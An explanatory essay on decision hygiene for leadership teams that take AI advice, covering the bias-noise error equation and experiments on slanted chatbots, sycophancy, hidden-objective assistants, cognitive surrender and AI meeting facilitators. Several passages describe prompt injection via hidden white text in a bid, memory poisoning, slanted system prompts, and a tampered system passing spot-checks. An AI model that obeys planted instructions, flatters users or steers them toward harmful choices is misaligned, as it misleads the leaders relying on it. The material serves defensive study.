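# Decision hygiene for leadership teams that rely on AI advice

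## What decision hygiene means and why AI advice calls for it

Decision hygiene is a set of routine procedures for preventing errors of judgment without knowing in advance which errors would occur. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in *Noise* (2021), a book largely about people who repeatedly judge similar cases, such as underwriters, judges and doctors. Ministers, executives and boards who take advice from AI systems have a related problem and can use some of the same remedies.

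In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He was trying to build models to help with decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness (DefenseScoop, *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*). In November 2026 a photographer photographed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a conference speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes most of his own speeches (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*).

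The general used the chatbot himself, but the prime minister received its output through Burnham's aide. A leader in that position may not know that AI helped produce the text. This matters little when the result is a more emotive speech, but summaries and option lists reach leaders the same way. AI advice here means any summary, forecast, option list or recommendation from an AI system that reaches a decision-maker, directly or through staff. Its use is common. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion (Min, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). In a 2026 survey, the consultancy Deloitte found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions.

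### The handwashing comparison

Kahneman explained the word "hygiene" in a podcast interview with Greenberg (2021), *Beyond cognitive biases*. A vaccine or a medicine works against a particular disease, whereas people who wash their hands never learn which germs they killed. Training executives to resist overconfidence is like a vaccine, because it assumes that overconfidence is their problem. Asking every executive to write down an estimate before the meeting is like washing hands. The book describes the aim as preventing "an unspecified range of potential errors before they occur" (quoted in the newsletter Blueprint).

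The comparison also explains why hygiene is hard to keep up. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony remarked that nobody is praised for the flu they did not catch. A board likewise cannot point to the bad acquisition that a procedure prevented, so the procedure is easy to drop when its members are busy.

Most of the procedures are simple. Several people judge the case independently, and someone then combines their judgments. They use the same scale and, where possible, rank options against each other instead of scoring each one in the abstract. They see information in a planned order, so that an early impression does not bias how they judge the rest. The procedure Kahneman thought most important comes from research on job interviews. He summed it up as "treat options like candidates" when he spoke to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*.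 A board weighing an acquisition would list the attributes that matter (price, legal risk, whether the key engineers will stay), assess each one separately from facts, and only then use intuition to form an overall view.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a shooting arcade in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A noisy team's shots scatter widely, while a biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, so an onlooker could predict roughly where the next one will go.

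The two add up in a formula that Kahneman traces to the mathematician Gauss:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the judgments and the truth. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors.

Suppose a project will cost 100 million euros, and five advisers, working separately, estimate 94, 102, 106, 110 and 118. Their errors are −6, 2, 6, 10 and 18. The average error is 6, which is the bias. The errors deviate from that average by −12, −4, 0, 4 and 12. The squares of those deviations average 64, so the noise is the square root of 64, or 8. The equation gives 36 + 64 = 100, which matches the average of the five squared errors.

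A minister who listens to one of the five at random therefore faces an expected squared error of 100. A minister who averages all five gets an estimate of 106 and a squared error of 36, because averaging removes the noise but not the bias.

The noise disappeared completely only because these five advisers were the entire pool. When advisers come from a larger pool with the same bias and noise, and their errors are independent, the noise in their average is divided by the square root of the number of advisers. In Kahneman's example, averaging 100 people's judgments cuts the noise by 90% and leaves the bias unchanged.

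| Independent advisers averaged | Bias | Noise left in the average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 52 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.8 | 36.64 |

Adding more advisers never brings the error below 36, and the improvement down the table depends on the advisers' independence, which is easily lost. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), an experimental paper on how language models respond to the opinions of people and other models, cites older research on humans to note that averaging can help when individual errors are independent, but social influence can reduce diversity and amplify shared errors.

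AI advice puts that independence at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the same five advisers all read an AI briefing with a cost estimate of 130 million, and each moves halfway towards it. Their estimates become 112, 116, 118, 120 and 124. Noise halves from 8 to 4, but bias triples from 6 to 18, so the mean squared error rises from 100 to 340. The team now looks better informed to whoever chairs the meeting, because its members agree more.

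Kahneman and Greenberg discussed a version of this problem in which the observer sees the target only from behind, so the scatter of the holes is visible but the position of the bull's-eye is not. An organisation can therefore measure its noise without knowing the right answer. Seeing only the scatter is a problem for a team with a shared AI source, because the scatter shrinks while the bias, which the team can't see, gets worse.

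The same arithmetic can also support following AI advice. If the briefing had said 100 million, moving halfway would have cut the mean squared error to 25. Kahneman told Greenberg that when a person and an algorithm have roughly comparable information, the algorithm should have the last word. Greenberg answered with cases where it should not, such as when the environment has changed since the training data was collected, or when the person has information the algorithm lacks. Senior decisions often meet both conditions. Still, a procedure that led a team to ignore good advice would also do harm, and a fair test of any safeguard has to count that harm.

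### Four faults in AI advice

AI advice can mislead through unintentional error, built-in bias, sycophancy or deliberate manipulation, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

Honest error is the most familiar way for AI advice to go wrong. The model lacks a fact, has an outdated one or invents one, and nobody intended the result. Kahneman's example was a program that approves a loan to a man even though the loan officer knows the police arrested him for fraud that morning. Kahneman was reassured that people can inspect an algorithm and diagnose its probable errors. They can do this with a simple scoring rule, but much less well with a large neural network. A chatbot's footnotes don't solve the problem. As Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, there is no reason to believe the source a chatbot names is the part of its data from which it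 generated the answer. A reader who has the time can still open the source and check whether it supports the claim.

Built-in slant is a consistent lean that comes from the training data or the developer's choices, though nobody aimed it at the decision at hand. If the police arrest black people disproportionately, a program that predicts crime from arrest records will reproduce that disproportion. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms remove noise but may introduce systematic bias in the process. In the equation, built-in slant counts as bias. Every user of the same model shares it, so polling more colleagues who use that model will not reduce it.

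Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. TechTarget's *AI sycophancy* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than humans did. It also describes work by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions but much more when they stated the same claim. The gap was 24 percentage points, and it widened as users expressed greater certainty, which executives are used to doing. However, a 2026 Carnegie Mellon working paper found that models were measurably sycophantic but still moved participants away from their starting positions on average.

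A sycophantic chatbot errs toward the view of whoever is asking. If five directors each consult one in private, each may come back a little surer of their original view, and across the group the errors look like noise. But when only the chief executive writes the prompt and circulates the output, everyone receives the chief executive's leaning as an analysis, and it becomes a bias they all share.

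Manipulated advice is advice that someone has deliberately shaped to push the recipient towards a choice without their knowledge. An employee might do this by wording the prompt a certain way, an outsider by planting a document where the system will retrieve it, or a developer by deliberately biasing the model. If the model's bias were accidental, it would be slant. Deloitte gives the example of a manufacturer that puts an AI on its board to surface risks. The manufacturer's directors then learn that people could manipulate the AI for personal agendas. Deloitte names neither the company nor a source, so the example is better evidence that consultants worry about manipulation than that it has happened. Experiments can measure how much faulty or manipulated advice sways people.

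### Why an adversary is a harder case

Kahneman and his co-authors designed decision hygiene to reduce noise, but it also reduces some bias. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people tend to reach a conclusion early and then look for support, and a procedure that makes them assess a problem in parts breaks that pattern. We therefore have reason to expect hygiene to help with honest error and, to some extent, with sycophancy. Slant is harder to correct, because independent judges cancel it out only if their sources lean in different directions.

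strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) quotes the book's description of hygiene as "prevention against an unidentified enemy". The enemy there is a figure of speech. Germs do not learn the washing rota and come round after it, and a human adversary can. If a ministry is known to consult three models, the adversary plants the same false document where all three will find it. If staff test the system every quarter on sample cases, a tampered system can answer the samples correctly.

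An adversary also chooses which decision to corrupt. Suppose a board makes 100 decisions a year, one of which is a merger worth more than the other 99 together. An adviser that fails once a year at random will get the merger wrong about once in a century, while an adversary who can corrupt one answer a year will pick the merger every time. Both advisers are right 99 times in 100, so the board could not tell them apart by their track records. The error equation still holds, since it is only arithmetic, but a good average no longer justifies confidence in the next answer.

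This argument is theoretical, and hygiene can still help. In the example of the five advisers, written estimates from before the briefing would have shown that the group's centre moved from 106 to 118 after the advisers read one document. That shift would not show whether the document was false or who wrote it, but it would give someone a reason to ask. Procedures against an adversary also need something that ordinary hygiene lacks, such as a channel the adversary does not control or a secret they do not know.

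### What kinds of evidence exist

Few experiments have tested real leadership teams, so most of what anyone can say about them comes from somewhere else.

Laboratory experiments can show that a practice caused a difference because they randomly assign people to work with or without it. Their participants are often students or online volunteers who have never met, have little at stake and have no boss present. An effect may well go in the same direction in a leadership team, but its size is much less certain, since rank, loyalty and ambition could each enlarge or shrink it.

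In a field study, Kahneman and a colleague had an insurer's underwriters price identical policies. The median difference was 55%, strategy+business reports, whereas 828 senior executives asked about expert judgment had expected about 10%. American sentencing comes close to a test of whether rules reduce such differences. A 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges for federal judges, and variability dropped significantly. The Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, and the disparity doubled. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges were happier after the ranges became advisory, which suggests that senior people may not welcome such rules.

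Underwriters and judges are professionals with expertise, so they resemble leaders more than students do. But they are meant to be interchangeable and they see thousands of similar cases, while a decision to close a plant or send troops comes once. Kahneman replied that anything that improves repeated decisions must also improve unique ones, even though noise is invisible in a single case. That is plausible, but nobody can check it in the usual way because a unique decision has no second run to compare it with.

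A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives a steadier estimate than any one of them. But pooling doesn't add data about people the original studies left out, so combining a hundred experiments on students gives a precise answer only about students.

Cases can show that something is possible but seldom establish cause, though they are tempting to rely on because they involve real leaders and real stakes. For example, President Trump reportedly asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, but no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026).

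Theory such as the error equation applies to ministers as much as to anyone else, provided its assumptions hold. Averaging assumes independent judgments, but members of a team who have worked together for years and read the same papers may not judge very independently.

### The practices and the faults they are meant to catch

A team can keep the AI briefing separate from its deliberation, so that members form their own views before any honest error or slant in the briefing reaches them all at once. Consulting several models is meant to expose errors peculiar to one of them. Organised dissent is aimed at sycophancy and at agreement that comes too easily, and it can come from an assigned devil's advocate, a colleague who really disagrees or an AI system told to object. Red teams, which are separate groups charged with attacking a plan or source before the decision, look for slant and signs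 of manipulation. Out-of-band verification guards against forged or altered messages by confirming them through a second channel that the sender did not supply. Keeping queries confidential prevents an adversary from learning what a leader is considering and timing an attempt at manipulation accordingly. Formal rules set out who may use which system for what, so that these measures don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. Decision records, made at the time, list the inputs, where they came from and why the team decided as it did. They come too late to prevent any of the four faults, but they let an investigator work out afterwards which one occurred.

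## How faulty or manipulated AI advice changes people's decisions

AI advice passes through several stages before it reaches a decision-maker, and accidental errors or deliberate tampering can corrupt it at each one. In most experiments where people received such advice, it changed their decisions substantially, and many did not notice.

### Where the advice can go wrong

AI advice can be corrupted as early as training. A language model learns from a very large body of text, and developers then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. An adversary can try to plant a falsehood or bias by getting documents into that text. The ratings can cause harm even without an adversary, because people like flattering answers and a model trained on their ratings may learn to flatter. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic, according to a BBC headline cited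 in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Advice can also be manipulated through a chatbot's instructions. The company that runs a chatbot, or a business that builds it into its own product, can insert hidden text before the user's message. This text usually sets the chatbot's tone and limits, but it can also set an aim. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used such instructions to make politically slanted chatbots for an experiment. They preferred this to retraining a model because it didn't require a large set of training data. Anyone with access to a ministry's chatbot settings could do the same at little cost.

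When a chatbot searches the web or summarises a file, outsiders can influence its answer by planting false claims or instructions in the text it reads. The model receives that text alongside the user's request and cannot reliably separate information from commands. For example, a company bidding for a government contract might add a line to its bid telling any AI system to describe it as the safest, in white type on a white page so that an official opening the file would not notice.

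Some assistants also keep notes about a user between conversations. If a planted document adds a false note, for instance that the minister has already ruled out the cheaper supplier, that note can affect answers weeks later, when nobody has the document open. Someone who checks the sources of those answers will not find the cause there.

Finally, the user can bias the advice by asking a leading question. A chief executive who types "Why is this merger a good idea?" is asking only for the arguments in favor. Stating an opinion first probably biases the advice further, as the British tests described earlier suggest. An adversary who learns what a leader is asking can tailor an attack at any of these stages.

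### Slanted chatbots and hidden objectives

Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans online, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, and told them only that they would be working with AI language models. Each person got a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations behind today's. In one task, participants played a city mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a first split to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then gave a final split.

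Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and moved the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, taking most of the money from public safety. So a conversation that typically lasted about five exchanges shifted around 8% of the budget against the mayor's own politics. Comparison with the neutral version confirmed the education shifts for both groups, but the welfare shifts less clearly.

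In a second task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects, such as the Lacey Act of 1900. On the subjects that liberals tend to support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction, so far that the liberal version had no additional effect. Yet when the researchers had given the neutral chatbot a standard political questionnaire, it came out as centrist and declined to take a position on 76% of the questions. A ministry that tests a chatbot's politics with a questionnaire could miss an influence like this.

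*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI assistants with hidden objectives affect people's decisions. The 233 participants faced hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again. One group got an honest assistant, and another got one with a hidden objective to push a harmful option. The third group's assistant had both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

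In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the assistant that had only a hidden objective, 59.6% with the one also given tactics, and 28.3% with the honest assistant. The paper's abstract instead gives 62.3% for the hidden objective alone and 35.8% for the honest assistant, which would narrow the gap from about 33 points to about 27. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. Participants in the financial scenarios switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to the honest assistant, and in about 5% after talking to either of the others.

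The tactics made some people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of those exposed to them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those exposed to the plain hidden objective. With roughly 40 people in each group, the difference is about six people and may be due to chance. If it is real, an adversary has little reason to add the tactics, since a simple hidden objective works as well and attracts less attention. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. However, nobody had real money at stake, and people might have been more careful if they had.

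### True statements that favour different policies

To see how the slanted chatbots had worked, Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the budget conversations. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the slanted versions and the neutral one. All three appealed to values and authority, oversimplified consequences and repeated themselves. But their framing differed. The conservative version emphasised citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised equity and vulnerable residents.

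Framing can sway a decision using only true statements. Suppose a transport minister asks a chatbot whether to keep subsidising a rural railway. One answer reports that 4,000 people commute on the line every day and that closing it would push many of them onto a congested road. Another reports that each journey costs the taxpayer 14 euros, five times the national average, and that a bus service would cost a third as much. All of these claims could be true, so a fact-checker would approve both answers, even though the first favours keeping the line and the second favours closing it.

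Fact-checking an answer sentence by sentence still catches inventions and crude forgeries, but it doesn't show what the chatbot left out, which is the source of the influence here. Finding omissions requires comparing the answer with one the chatbot could have given instead. Red teams do this with swap tests, in which they exchange the parties or options in a question to see whether the advice changes.

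### Sycophancy and the sense of being right

Sycophantic advice follows the user's own framing of a situation. In part of the *Science* study of 11 models mentioned earlier, Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

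The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such replies affect them. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. The figures from the real conflicts are probably the better guide, since those participants knew the whole story and cared about it.

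Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Their non-sycophantic chatbot gave disapproving replies about what the user had done, and they included no neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. The 25% therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and flattery alone may have a smaller effect.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the chatbot that gave them. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated both kinds of reply about equally objective. A leader's satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that its advice is good. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the flattery worked partly by leaving information out, as in the railway example.

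These were personal quarrels, so the same percentages may not apply to an acquisition or a budget. But some leadership decisions resemble these quarrels, such as whether to apologise to customers or give way to a cabinet colleague.

### Cognitive surrender

Disputes and budgets have no agreed right answer, so it is hard to measure how much worse a decision became. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with right answers from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known example of the type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents.

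In the first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory each tried seven puzzles. A third worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer, stated confidently, to others. People consulted it about half the time, and when they received a wrong answer, they followed it in 79.8% of cases. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. It is an extreme form of overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice when one's own judgment or a check would have done better.

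The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people online. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| Share of puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI available and correct | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
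| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from the chatbot, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But wrong advice still left these people 18.7 points below their unaided score (bottom row), compared with 11.7 points for the unpaid group. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but these figures don't clearly show that they reduced the damage from a wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures in the third experiment rest on one puzzle per person. Leaders would also struggle to get this kind of feedback, since a board may wait years to find out whether an acquisition was a mistake, and even then its members may disagree.

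The same figures also support using AI. If the rates in the first row stayed the same regardless of the chatbot's reliability, using it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise people's average accuracy from 46% to about 69%. That should reassure a team worried about random, unintentional errors, though an adversary would choose which decision the chatbot gets wrong.

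People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Time pressure lowered accuracy overall. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong was 20.4% without the time limit and 12.1% with it. These people had chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may differ from the other participants.

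### When the AI gives its reasons

A leader might hope to catch a bad recommendation by reading the argument for it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the proposals were entries in a real competition on global health equity, and that 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a written rationale.

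People deferred more to the AI when it gave a rationale. *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026) reports that agreement with the AI was 19 percentage points higher than in the group without it, and another 5 points higher when the AI supplied a narrative rationale. More agreement is not necessarily a fault, since the AI may have been right. Proposals that experts rated highly but the AI recommended rejecting are more telling. In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a researcher on the project said that evaluators who saw only the recommendation overrode these mistaken rejections about 80% of the time, while those who also read a rationale followed the AI too much.

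One plausible explanation is that a bare verdict forces readers to think of their own reasons and notice when they can't find any, while a fluent rationale lets them skip that step. Lane and colleagues warn that narrative explanations may increase the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential. Colleagues still need the AI's reasons in order to check its advice, so it doesn't follow that leaders are better off with unexplained verdicts. But it may help leaders to read the reasons after forming a view.

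### Do expertise, warnings or labels protect people?

Expertise offers only limited protection against bad AI advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same screening experiment, reports that the rationales significantly influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a description of another experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to that description, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This second-hand account suggests that an AI's good record can make people less careful.

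In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. Trust is probably easier for an organisation to change than reasoning ability.

Recognizing that a chatbot is biased doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. In the political experiment, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot correctly said afterwards that it was biased, but the researchers found no sign that it had influenced them less than the rest. The sample was small for this comparison, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. People who said they knew more about AI than the general population were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. Fisher and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because they could not assign knowledge at random.

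The evidence on disclosure is firmer because Cheng and colleagues assigned it at random. In one experiment, they showed 801 people AI-generated replies and told some of them that a person had written the reply. People who believed it came from an AI system trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but the sycophantic version affected their judgment just as much. Requiring staff to label AI-written briefings may be useful for other reasons, such as tracing an error afterwards, but it should not be counted on to make readers resistant to sycophancy.

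A label only identifies the author. A warning about which way the advice might lean would give the reader more information, but neither Cheng's group nor Fisher's tested one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that future work could explore teaching people about sycophancy in advance, as some researchers do with misinformation.

### How far the results apply to leaders

None of these experiments tested ministers, chief executives or boards. The participants in the budget, sycophancy and puzzle experiments were members of the public, recruited online or through a university laboratory. The expert screeners and the recruiters come closest to senior decision-makers, but they were judging proposals and applications rather than running organisations. Wharton Executive Education (2026) says Shaw and Nave's work on cognitive surrender has significant implications for anyone who manages people. That is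 a reasonable inference, but the puzzles in their experiments are very different from management decisions.

Leaders could be harder to mislead than these participants because they often know the subject well, can lose their jobs over a bad decision, and rarely have to decide within 30 seconds of reading something. But they are also used to acting on summaries they haven't checked, and their confidence invites sycophancy, which could make them easier to mislead. Unlike participants in the puzzle experiments, leaders have staff who can verify a claim, but that helps less if the staff rely on the same chatbot.

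## What a shared AI briefing does to a group's discussion

Most experiments on AI advice test people one at a time, but boards and cabinets decide as groups. Groups are useful partly because their members know different things. The finance director has heard that a lender is nervous, and the head of operations knows that a plant may fail its next inspection. Neither fact helps unless someone mentions it. Discussing a briefing that everyone has read leaves less time for such facts, and any error in the briefing reaches every member at once.

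### Hidden profiles and the common-knowledge effect

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, experimental tasks in which a group finds the best option only if each member shares facts that the others don't have. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment. In a small version, three directors choose between two sites for a factory, and every advantage counts equally.

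| Director | Known advantages of the northern site | Known advantages of the southern site |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Rail link, tax rebate | Larger plot, nearby port, lower rent |
| Personnel | Rail link, skilled workers | Larger plot, nearby port, lower rent |
| Operations | Rail link, spare grid capacity | Larger plot, nearby port, lower rent |

Each director knows the same three advantages of the south and two of the north, so all three arrive preferring the south. But together they know four advantages of the north, which makes it the better site. If they voted before talking, they would unanimously choose the worse site.

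In the original experiment, groups whose members all had every fact chose the best candidate 83% of the time. Groups do much worse when the facts are scattered among members. In three recent experiments, unaided groups found the best option 28% to 33% of the time.

The main reason is that groups spend their discussion on what everyone already knows, which is called the common-knowledge effect. This is partly chance, because a fact that five people know has five chances of coming up. People also trust common facts more. If the finance director mentions the rail link, two colleagues can confirm it, but nobody can confirm the tax rebate. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) calls this social validation. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes) lists two further causes: there may be too many facts to remember,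 and people more easily recall those that favour the option they already preferred.

The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that different American agencies each had clues to the plot but none put them all together.

Groups may overlook fewer of the facts that only some members know if they believe their problem has a provable answer. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) explored this idea by having groups of students discuss a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it. Leaders deciding whether to close a plant seldom have that belief to motivate them.

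### How a briefing can crowd out private knowledge

To estimate roughly what a briefing could do, suppose a team of five has six facts that everyone knows and ten private ones, two per member. Anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of raising it. A common fact then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and a private fact with probability 30%. On average, about five of the six common facts and three of the ten private ones come up.

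Now everyone reads an AI briefing containing ten new facts. With unlimited time, the group would discuss about 13 common facts and still discuss three private ones. But if it only has time for eight facts, in the same proportions, the number of private facts falls to about one and a half, even though nobody has forgotten anything or decided to withhold it.

The 30% is invented, and conscientious members might deliberately raise facts the briefing left out. A briefing could even help if staff asked each member for facts beforehand and included them, because each of those facts would then have an 83% chance of coming up instead of 30%. But an AI system that writes a briefing from the organisation's documents can't include what members have never written down.

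There is some evidence that an AI system's remarks affect what teams talk about. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) gave 20 teams of three or four people a puzzle and a voice assistant that delivered scripted clues. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even though they generally didn't trust it and 77% of participants didn't consider it part of the team. Riedl and colleagues think static instructions would probably have similar effects, so the result is relevant to written briefings. They did not test whether the extra attention reduced discussion of facts that only one member knew.

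### More agreement and less accuracy

The five advisers described earlier agreed more after reading a shared briefing, but their estimates became less accurate. A variant of that example shows how the same advice can help each member and still harm the group. Suppose five members estimate the cost of a project. Their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error of the group's average is then

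20² / 5 = 80

All five now read the same AI estimate, which is 20 too high, and each moves halfway towards it. This halves everyone's own error but adds 10 from the AI estimate. The mean squared error of the group's average becomes

10² / 5 + 10² = 20 + 100 = 120

The spread of the estimates has halved, but the group's average is less accurate.

Each member is now more accurate, with expected squared error falling from 400 to 200, because averaging two estimates with errors of similar size cancels some of the error.

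Averaging five estimates already cancels most of the members' errors, so the group gains little from the shared advice and takes on an error that averaging can't remove.

With these numbers, the AI briefing helps both the members and the group if its error is below about 15. If the error is between about 15 and 35, the briefing helps each member but harms the group, and above about 35 it harms both. Asking members whether the briefing improved their own estimates would therefore not show whether it improved the group's.

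Real groups may resist a shared error better than these five do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for AI errors in the crowd forecasts of Metaculus, a prediction website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts had moved towards language models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed one. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models Spiro tested, and the site uses a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would barely move. A board whose members all receive the same document has less protection against a shared error.

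### AI systems that manage the discussion

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI system can take part in a meeting: process interventions, such as keeping time, summarising and drawing out quiet members, and content interventions, which add information, judgments or recommendations. A briefing is a content intervention, but most of the experiments with encouraging results concern process interventions.

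Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task in which they had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o, who had no information about the cities. The AI facilitator called on quiet members far more often than the human facilitators did. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of unaided groups, and the AI-facilitated groups mentioned about three more facts on average.

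Groups with the AI facilitator made no better decisions than unaided groups. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for unaided groups, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with the AI facilitator had simply tallied the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. They mentioned the facts but gave more weight to those about the city that all five members had favoured at the start.

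Córdova and colleagues had more success with 138 groups of three, who were choosing a candidate for a faculty job. They built a facilitator on GPT-5 and did not tell it which candidate was best. When it rated an intervention as likely to help, it offered a summary, nudged a quiet member or objected to an early consensus. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% of groups without it.

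The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, but the discussions differed. With group-wide messages, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. With private messages, they revealed only slightly more than unaided groups but repeated common facts roughly half as often. Participants preferred the group-wide version, and some disliked the idea of colleagues receiving different messages.

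Part of the gain in this experiment may have come from persuading a dissenting member to agree, because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the facilitator made unanimity more likely. The members also began with different favourites, whereas those in Alsobay's groups had all been given reasons to prefer the same wrong city. That may help explain why the facilitator improved decisions here but not in Alsobay's experiment, though the models and the timing of their messages also differed. If so, a briefing that recommends one option could make a wrong choice harder to correct, because it could lead all the members to prefer that option before anyone speaks.

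An AI that facilitates a discussion can also influence its outcome. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 879 people work in groups of three to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high. But one type of facilitator reduced the average share given to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no facilitator. The transcripts suggest that facilitators sometimes made an unusual proposal more prominent by restating it.

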